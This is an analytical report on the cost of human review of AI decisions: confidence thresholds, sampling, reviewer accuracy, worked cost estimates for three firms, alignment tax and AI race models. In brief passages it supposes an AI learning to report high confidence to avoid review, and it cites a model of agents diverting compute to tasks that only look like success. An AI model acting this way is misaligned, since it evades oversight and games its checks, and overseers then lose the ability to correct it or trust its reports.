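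The cost of delay depends on the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) account for the extra waiting that each referral causes for later cases. Under their rule, the machine needs less confidence to act alone when the queue is long. This saves money, but people then check least when they are busiest, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of overloaded reviewers.

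### Confidence thresholds

To set a confidence threshold, a firm has the machine score how likely each of its answers is to be right. People then check a batch of answers and find the lowest score above which enough of them are correct. After that, answers that score higher go out automatically and the rest go to a person.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested this on a small language model that answered questions, mostly about short passages of text. The model was right 81% of the time on the kinds of questions used to train the confidence score and 65% of the time on six other sets of questions.

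| Required accuracy of automatic answers | Review share, familiar questions | Review share, other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.5% | 60.9% |
| 95% | 37.9% | 79.3% |
| 97% | 61.8% | 91.0% |

Each further gain in accuracy costs more. Reaching 95% accuracy on 1,000 familiar questions takes 379 reviews, which expose about 160 errors. At $1.33 a review, that is roughly $3 per error. Going from 95% to 97% takes another 239 reviews, which expose only about 20 more errors, at $16 each.

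Alves and Vermeersch trained their score on the model's internal state. When they instead asked the model how confident it was, it gave only eight different values, and no threshold on those values reached even 90% accuracy.

Larger models do better at this, but unevenly. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%). But to meet an accuracy target of 76% with a statistical safety margin, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases to a human and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could meet the target only by referring every case. For a target of 85%, every system had to refer more than 90%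 of cases. These results assume that human reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the study did not measure.

A high rate of caught errors can also reflect a high rate of human review. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) describes a system that sorted human-rights cases and sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to a person. The cases it decided alone were 96.8% correct, and its uncaught errors made up 0.5% of all cases. These two figures imply that it decided only about 16% of cases alone and sent the other 84% to people. Sending that many cases at random would have caught about 84% of the errors. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) reports that a cautious threshold for spotting factory defects sent 88% of images to people.

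Finding a safe threshold also takes expert time. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied an AI that answers questions about financial reports while a second AI scores the answers and sends weak ones back for another try. As experts checked more trial answers, the share that could safely be released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers had errors. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work.

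*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that a firm first work out the largest share of cases its staff can review. If no threshold keeps reviews within that limit and achieves the required accuracy, the firm shouldn't automate the process.

### Random samples

In random sampling, the machine acts on every case and a person later checks a few chosen by chance. If the sample contains too many errors, the firm corrects the machine or stops it. Utah's prescription pilots are meant to end with this kind of after-the-fact review.

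Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and a person checks 150 of them, which takes five hours and costs $200. If a fault spoils 2% of decisions, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

The firm will almost certainly learn about the fault, but the sample will contain only about three of the 200 bad decisions, and all 200 will already have taken effect. If the agent makes two disastrous decisions a month, the sample has a 3% chance of including either of them. Sampling therefore suits frequent, small errors that share a cause.

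Small samples can also be falsely reassuring. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked facts that an AI had extracted from plans for clinical trials. They agreed with 35 of the 40 facts extracted with the lowest confidence and with all 24 in a random sample. But even if the AI were wrong 12% of the time, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

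### Limits on size and reversibility

A firm can also refer every action above a certain size, or every action it can't undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that asks for approval if its chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first applies fixed rules to block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, then sends everything else to a person.

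Size limits work well when a few cases carry most of the risk. If a firm makes 9,000 payments averaging $100 and 1,000 averaging $5,000, reviewing only the larger 10% covers 85% of the money. These limits also work when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. But harm can build up in small steps. With a limit of $500 per payment, an agent could send $9,800 in 20 payments of $490 without human review. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the total, like the credit limits that brokers apply to all of a customer's orders together.

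### Whether the reviewer improves accuracy

A referral helps only if the reviewer does better than the machine on the cases referred. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed 370 results from experiments published up to mid-2023. They found that people working with AI did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

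Two experiments in that analysis used the same design but had opposite results. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

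*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the early studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. But the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, again found a loss on average. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the update can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Newer experiments show why referral often adds little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online, on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and referring questions to people according to confidence raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7% and people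 scored 28.4%, so sending all of these to a person would have lowered accuracy. Experts would presumably have done better than these participants, but newer models would also do better than GPT-5-mini.

Reviewers can also overrule a machine that is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who had help from a 90% accurate model were only 76% accurate at judging whether others were lying.

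People and AI do better together when they know different things or make different mistakes. This fits the evidence from the Zhejiang loan officers, who helped most when they learned facts the lending model didn't have. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate if the person misjudges how much their own evidence overlaps with the AI's.

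Humans and AI together have clearly beaten AI alone in some studies. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while relying on a perfect choice of AI partner for each question would have scored only about 75%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI systems diagnosed written cases better than either alone. But pooling several opinions on every case costs more than having one reviewer check a few.

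**A large trial in breast screening**

The strongest evidence for selective review comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual practice. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice. They did 44.2% less reading, and their false positives did not increase significantly.

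About 90% of images went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which explains nearly all of the drop in work. The extra cancers detected may have another cause, because the software also helped radiologists interpret the images. The trial supports removing a second human check but not removing human review entirely, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

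### Confident errors and reviewers out of practice

A confidence threshold never sends a human the errors a model makes with high confidence. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 got about 16% of cases wrong in the half where its confidence was highest. A firm that accepted that half automatically would miss those errors. Saketos and colleagues point out that the firm wouldn't learn from them either, because it finds out whether an answer was right only when a person checks it. For this reason, Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check some high-confidence answers.

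Selective review also gives reviewers a harder mix of cases. At the 95% target in Alves and Vermeersch's test, 43% of the answers sent for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Harder cases probably take longer, so reviewers' hours fall by less than the number of cases they review. If the easy 62% of cases take one minute each and the hard 38% take four, sending people only the hard ones cuts their caseload by 62% but their hours by only 29%.

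Reviewers may forget what a normal case looks like if they rarely see one, or what to do in an emergency if emergencies are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises firms to budget for practice, because being on an emergency contact list doesn't keep a person's skills up. Two hours of practice a month at $40 an hour would cost $960 a year per reviewer. It is unclear how much skill reviewers lose without practice, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the experiments they pooled don't settle the question.

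### Keeping the power to change course

Accuracy scores compare decisions with a fixed set of right answers, but people sometimes need to change what counts as right. Suppose a lender's AI predicts defaults better than any loan officer. After a flood, the managers decide to keep lending to damaged shops, even though more of them will default. A test of default prediction would count this as a mistake, but people may want to keep making such decisions themselves.

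*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Neither condition depends on accuracy. The lender's managers would need to know what the AI is doing, have the authority to change its rules, and have staff who can make loans in the meantime.

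People can keep this kind of control while reviewing only a small share of cases. Managers who read a random sample each month, revise the limits and practise running the process without the AI may have more control than officers who approve every loan without reading the file. Using a confidence threshold alone gives weaker control, because the machine's scores determine which cases people see. If the machine is overconfident, or learns to report high confidence to avoid review, people will see fewer of the cases that might make them want to change how the process runs.

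## From measured costs to a competitive penalty

Managers who keep control by reading a monthly sample pay for far fewer reviews than a lender whose officers read every file, but a rival may pay for none. How much business a firm loses by reviewing depends on what the reviews cost, minus the cost of the errors they prevent, and on how customers react if its prices rise or its service slows. None of the studies so far measures every step from review costs to lost business, so an estimate has to combine measurements from several industries with some guesses.

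### The penalty per item

net cost per item = review share × (labour + value lost per unit of delay × delay + margin lost to false vetoes − prevented loss)

The amounts in brackets are averages over the items that people review, not over all items. This matters when a firm sends its riskiest cases to people, because those contain more errors than the rest.

Suppose a company charges $10 to handle a customer complaint with an AI agent and earns a margin of $2 after running costs but before review costs. People check a tenth of the complaints. Each check costs $1.33 in labour, $1.00 in business lost through delay and 17 cents in false vetoes, and prevents an expected loss of 50 cents. The net cost is $2.00 per check, or an average of 20 cents per complaint, which is 10% of the margin.

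Firms can measure some of these terms much better than others.

| Term | Best evidence | What a firm still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | 0.8% of AI agents' actions are irreversible; the Zhejiang lender reviews every loan | Which cases its own rules or its AI will send to people |
| Labour | 8 to 33 seconds for an approval prompt, half an hour for a business loan | Little, since it can time its own reviewers |
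| Value lost to delay | Winning margins in London share trading | Almost everything outside trading, such as how many borrowers leave |
| False vetoes | Volunteers refused 8% to 14% of an agent's harmless requests | What the blocked items would have earned |
| Prevented loss | Profit on loans whose terms officers changed | How often rare accidents would happen without review |

### From cost to price and market share

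The company can absorb the 20 cents or raise its price by 2%. If $10 was its most profitable price, the choice hardly affects its profit. At that price, a company that earns $2 on each $10 sale would lose about 5% of its customers for each 1% it added to the price. If it would lose fewer, it would already be charging more. Passing on the full 20 cents would therefore lose it about 10% of its customers, while absorbing the 20 cents would reduce its margin by 10%. In both cases, net cost divided by margin is a fair estimate of the share of profit lost, as long as the cost is small and rivals don't change their prices.

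*Pass-through*, the part of a cost increase that a firm adds to its price, determines how much of the penalty takes the form of lost customers. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings estimated it for Belgian manufacturers in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices* (2019). A typical firm raises its price by about 6% when its costs rise by 10% and its rivals' prices stay the same. Small firms pass on the full increase and large ones about half.

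The customers' response is the *price elasticity*, the percentage of sales a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. For AI models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above one, using daily price differences between companies that host the same model. *State of AI* (2026) gives a far lower figure, with a 10% lower price going along with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but it compares different models, and the cheap ones may be worse. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 35% of 69 people who pay for ChatGPT said that after a 25% price rise they would switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. That implies an elasticity of about 1.4, though people don't always do what they say. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, because customers have more chances to leave over several years.

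There is no comparable figure for how AI customers respond to delay. An estimate that counts customers who leave because of a wait as lost margin would double-count them if it also included them in lost market share.

### Three estimates

**A trading firm**

The London data suggest that the most successful firm made about £12.6 million a year from races to trade at outdated prices. Suppose that this is its entire profit and that it alone adds an automatic check to every order. The check takes 3 microseconds in the low case and 46 microseconds, the median winning margin, in the high case. If winning margins below the median are evenly spread, a 3-microsecond delay makes the firm lose about 3% of the races it used to win. The check is assumed to prevent an accident as large as Citigroup's ($48 million) once in 100 years in the low case and once in 500 years in the high case. The assumed exchange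 rate is $1.30 to the pound.

| Per year | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races lost to delay | £0.38 million | £6.3 million | Measured margins, applied to one firm by assumption |
| Running the check | £0.07 million | £0.07 million | SEC estimate |
| Prevented loss | −£0.37 million | −£0.07 million | Size from Citigroup, frequency assumed |
| **Net cost** | **£0.08 million** | **£6.3 million** | |
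| **Share of profit** | **0.6%** | **50%** | |

The delay has by far the largest effect on the penalty. Raising the delay from 3 to 46 microseconds adds 47 percentage points, while making accidents five times rarer adds about two. These figures are for a preset limit. If a person had to approve each order instead, the firm would lose essentially all of its £12.6 million.

**A lender**

On a loan of 160,000 yuan, the Zhejiang lender would earn 12,109 yuan by following its AI. A loan officer meets every borrower for half an hour, at an assumed 150 yuan an hour. Across the two versions of the Zhejiang study, the officers' effect on profit ranges from a loss of 0.5% of the amount lent to a gain of 0.2%. This figure replaces separate estimates of false vetoes and prevented losses, although it excludes borrowers whom the officers refused.

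| Per loan, in yuan | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 75 | 75 | Measured time, assumed wage |
| Borrowers lost to delay | 0 | 605 | Assumed (none or 5% leave) |
| Officers' effect on profit | −320 | 800 | Two versions of one study |
| **Net cost** | **−245** | **1,480** | |
| **Share of profit** | **−2%** | **12%** | |

In the low case the lender gains from its officers, so competition would give it no reason to remove them. The result varies by 9 percentage points with the quality of the officers' judgement and by 5 points with the number of borrowers lost. Doubling the officers' pay would change it by 0.6 points, so a lender that looks only at wages will learn very little about its penalty.

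**A software firm**

At the company that told its engineers to double their output, a developer opens 44.3 pull requests a month. At wages of $75 an hour, plus $856 a month for the AI tool, each pull request costs about $290. Suppose each one brings in $390, a margin of $100, and takes a colleague half an hour to review.

| Per pull request | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review share | 10% | 100% | Assumed |
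| Labour | $37.50 | $37.50 | Assumed time, CFTC wage |
| Delay | $0 | $10 | Assumed |
| False vetoes | $0 | $8 | Assumed (none or 2% of good changes) |
| Prevented loss | −$20 | −$5 | Assumed ($1,000 saved in one review in 50 or one in 200) |
| **Net cost per pull request** | **$1.75** | **$50.50** | |
| **Share of margin** | **2%** | **about 50%** | |

The review share has the largest effect. Reviewing a tenth of the changes instead of all of them lowers the penalty from 50% to 5% when every other input is at its high value. The assumed margin has the second-largest effect, since a firm that earned $300 per pull request would lose only 18%.

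In the high case, review adds about 17% to the firm's costs. By the Belgian estimate, the firm would raise its price by about 10%. With an elasticity of 1.1, it would lose 11% of its sales and a fifth of its profit. With an elasticity of 4, which fits the assumed margin better, it would lose about 40% of its sales and nearly half of its profit. In the low case, it would lose less than 2% of its sales even with an elasticity of 4.

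### What makes the penalty large or small

**Whether rivals have the same review step**

A cost that every firm bears is much easier to pass on to customers than one that a single firm bears. In *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017) studied American oil refineries during the fracking boom, when crude oil became much cheaper for some refineries than for others. According to the NBER's summary, *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs* (2018), refineries passed on little of a cost change that affected only themselves, 20% of changes specific to their market, 35% of national ones and 95% of global ones.

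The Belgian results are consistent with this. A typical firm there also raises its price by about 4% when its rivals raise theirs by 10%. If all firms' costs rise by 10%, firms therefore keep responding to each other's increases until prices have risen by the full 10%.

If the software firm in the high case passed on costs as refineries do, it would absorb nearly all of the $50.50 if it were the only firm reviewing code, but only about $2.50 if every competitor had to do the same. Customers would then pay around 12% more and presumably buy less software, but no firm would lose market share to another. The trading firm would do even better, because it would lose no races if every firm added the same delay, and in the low case the check would save it £300,000 a year.

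Oil refining is very different from software, so the direction of this effect is more likely to hold for software than its size. A duty also helps a firm only against rivals that are subject to it. California's privacy agency, for example, expects its rules to send some business out of state.

**Whether the winner takes everything**

A firm that is slightly worse than its rivals loses a little business in some markets and nearly all of it in others. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) compared 16 firms that traded Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014 and found that a firm's rank in speed mattered more than its absolute speed. The estimates imply daily revenue of about 51,000 Swedish kronor for the fastest firm, 26,000 for the others in the top five and 11,000 for the rest. A delay that moved the fastest firm to second place would cost it about half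 of its revenue, and one that pushed it out of the top five would cost it nearly 80%.

Exchange upgrades that made some firms faster than others gave similar results, so speed was probably a cause of the higher revenue, not just a sign of a well-run firm. Competition didn't reduce the advantage either. Revenue stayed just as concentrated over the five years, even though new firms entered and the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10.

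The penalty for falling behind looks more gradual in the market for AI models. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch models, usually kept its lead for only a few months, and that no model led in every kind of work. A company that falls behind therefore has a chance to recover. But an AI developer that expects the first very powerful system to decide the whole competition is in a position more like the Swedish traders'.

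**Whether the firm pays for the errors**

Suppose a review costs $10 and prevents an expected $30 of damage. If the firm would bear all of the damage, it gains $20 by reviewing. If it would bear only a fifth, it spends $10 to save $6, so it has a reason to stop reviewing, even though stopping would save $10 and cause an expected $30 of damage. In this example, making the firm liable for at least a third of the damage would remove that reason.

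Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, severe failures. They also expect some firms to sell guarantees on the results of AI work, which would make careful checking part of the product. That seems plausible where a customer can identify the damage and prove who caused it, but it would do little about harm spread thinly over many people.

**Whether machines keep getting cheaper**

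The time a human review takes changes little from year to year, while the machine's work gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy AI models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. In the table, an agent's draft costs an assumed $1.00 today and gets cheaper at the faster rate, while a two-minute human check stays at $1.33.

| | Now | In 3 years | In 5 years |
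|---|---|---|---|
| Machine cost per draft | $1.00 | $0.15 | $0.04 |
| Total if people check every draft | $2.33 | $1.48 | $1.38 |
| Compared with a rival without review | 2.3 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Total if people check a tenth | $1.13 | $0.28 | $0.18 |
| Compared with a rival without review | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | 4 times |
| Review share that adds 10% to cost | 7.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

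A firm that wants to keep the extra cost at 10% therefore has to halve its review share about every 13 months. The same problem arises with time, because a faster agent doesn't shorten a two-minute check.

The ratios in the table overstate the competitive penalty in some markets. Human review adds at most $1.33 to the cost of a draft, or an average of 13 cents if people check a tenth of the drafts. A customer who pays $10 to have a complaint resolved may not care about 13 cents. The ratio becomes decisive only if competition pushes the price down towards the machine's cost.

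Machine costs may also fall more slowly than this. Du found no clear decline in prices for the most advanced models, and Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token (the unit of text that AI companies bill for) stayed roughly constant as buyers moved to better models. If the draft still costs $1.00 in five years because the firm uses a smarter agent, checking a tenth of drafts adds only 13%.

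### From these studies to oversight-preserving AI

The firms in the studies could usually choose which items to review, and could stop if review wasn't worthwhile. Oversight-preserving AI would take that choice away. If a firm would choose to review 10% of its pull requests but its AI requires review of all of them, the penalty in the software example is 50% instead of 5%. Costs measured at firms that chose what to review therefore probably understate the costs of using an AI with a fixed review rule.

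Other errors go in the opposite direction. The 10.2% gap in the car-loan experiment comes from replacing underwriters with a machine, so it doesn't measure the effect of requiring human sign-off. For the Zhejiang officers, who could change an AI's terms, the effect on profit ranges from a gain of about 3% to a loss of about 7%.

Self-selection can also make review seem to reduce output more than it does. Claude Code users in automatic mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, but they had chosen that mode themselves.

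Vendors' figures should also be read skeptically. For example, the reported rise of more than 400% in review times comes from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Anthropic's tester study is better designed, but Anthropic sells the classifier that did well in it, so other groups should repeat the test.

The opposite mistake is to treat a preset limit as a human decision. American brokers pay $92,000 a year for automatic checks in which nobody looks at the orders, so counting that figure as the cost of human oversight would make oversight look cheap.

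Much of the evidence also concerns systems that firms have since replaced, such as the car lender's simple formula and YouTube's software from 2020. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the oversight research it draws on is older than agents that work for long periods. The age of the evidence could bias the estimates in either direction. Better systems make fewer errors, so reviewers have fewer to prevent, but firms also trust these systems with larger actions, so each error can do more damage.

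### Human review as an alignment tax

AI safety researchers use a broader term, "alignment tax", for the cost of making an AI system safe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of a system that does what people intend (an aligned system) compared with an unaligned alternative. This cost can be money, developers' time, computing power or worse performance. It ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the point where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

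The AI researcher Jan Leike separates three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* makes the finished system worse at some task. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the difference, so a system that must always produce two answers and pick the better one has a 100% tax. A *development tax* is the expense of making the system safe, and a *time-to-deployment tax* is the time this adds before launch. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes almost the same division, into performance, cost and date.

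A human decision point can involve all three. If a draft costs $1.00 and checking it costs $1.33, checking every draft is much like a 133% performance tax, and checking a tenth of them is like a 13% one. Building the approval system is a development cost, which a large firm can spread over millions of items. Utah's staged start for AI prescriptions, which limits the company to 500 patients in its first 12 weeks, is a time-to-deployment tax. It applies once, while a performance tax applies to every item.

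Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, partly because developers can switch easily between AI models. The short-run evidence suggests an elasticity just above one, at which a company that charged 10% more would lose roughly 11% of its sales, which is painful but survivable. But Leike was writing about the long run, when more customers will have had time to leave.

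The tax can also be negative. OpenAI's customers mostly preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. Raters even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The tax on human review is also negative when reviewers add more value than they cost, as in the low case for the lender.

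### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can erode safety even when everyone understands the danger. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe one, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

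Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams start at the same safety level and one lowers its own by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the lower safety costs it *δ*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

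If the result is above 1, every team chooses full safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If two teams mind losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety.

The term *μ* connects this model to the penalty formula. It is large when differences in ability matter much more than the speed a team gains by cutting safety, which means the penalty for safety is small. With *μ* = 4, two teams keep full safety even at *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore predicts that teams will keep safeguards that barely slow them down and cut those that slow them a lot. However, the model assumes that a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else, and a firm that can push its losses onto others will cut more.

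The race is more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

Later models let the players respond to one another. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races while its rival pauses accepts lower safety in return for speed. If the two are equally capable and the racer lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 54% when the outcome depends heavily on luck (*σ* = 1 in the model's formula), but to 73% when luck matters little (*σ* = 0.15). The benefit of racing also depends on the winner's advantage, and neither side gains much if losing a safe race is nearly as good as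 winning it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In one pattern it describes, the leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews such models and reports Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy was safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but teams in that model choose once and can't react to a rival. The newer models are probably a better fit for firms that watch each other for years.

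### Does a small penalty grow?

A firm that earns less has less to invest, so it may fall further behind each year. Suppose two firms of equal size reinvest all their profits, and one earns 5% less because of human review. If its rival grows by 20% a year, the firm with human review grows by 19%, and after ten years its share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to 48%. If the rival doubles every year, the share falls to 44%. If human review cuts profits by 50% and the rival grows by 20% a year, the share falls to 30%.

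On these assumptions, a penalty of a few percent takes decades to push a firm out of an ordinary market. But the damage grows faster in a faster-growing industry, and a firm may give up its reviews long before it fails. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If managers behave the same way, a small penalty could lead one firm to drop its safeguards and its rivals to follow. The participants were playing an idealised game, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its strength.

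*Switching costs* can protect a careful firm for a while, because customers who change AI suppliers have to rebuild their tools, permissions and tests. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of mid-2025 in which closed models (which only their developers or approved partners can run) handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter, although open models cost about a sixth as much and performed about 90% as well.

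That protection weakened within about a year. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, and total use of the laboratories' models was still rising. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adds that OpenRouter's customers are the most sensitive to price, and that large companies with tested systems move more slowly. Still, a firm with a lasting cost disadvantage shouldn't count on keeping its customers forever, and new customers have no switching costs.

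Trust may last longer because some customers will pay for it. Banks, hospitals and public agencies need a supplier that keeps records and accepts legal responsibility, and a human sign-off can be part of what they are buying. The bank customers in Germany followed advice more closely when a banker had worked on it. Other strengths may protect a firm too, judging by share prices. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in the specialist AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also have large businesses outside AI, fell by about 1%. Neither the German result nor the share prices show how much more customers would pay for human review.

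Shared rules have the best evidence, since studies of refineries and manufacturers find that firms can pass on a common cost. They can also solve a problem that no firm has a reason to solve alone. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to tasks that only look like success. This raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, so a firm that pays to verify its agents' work shares the benefit of lower risk with its rivals. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off. But adding verification without cutting capacity doesn't necessarily help, because it raises wages and makes useful work less profitable for the agents, which partly undoes the gain.
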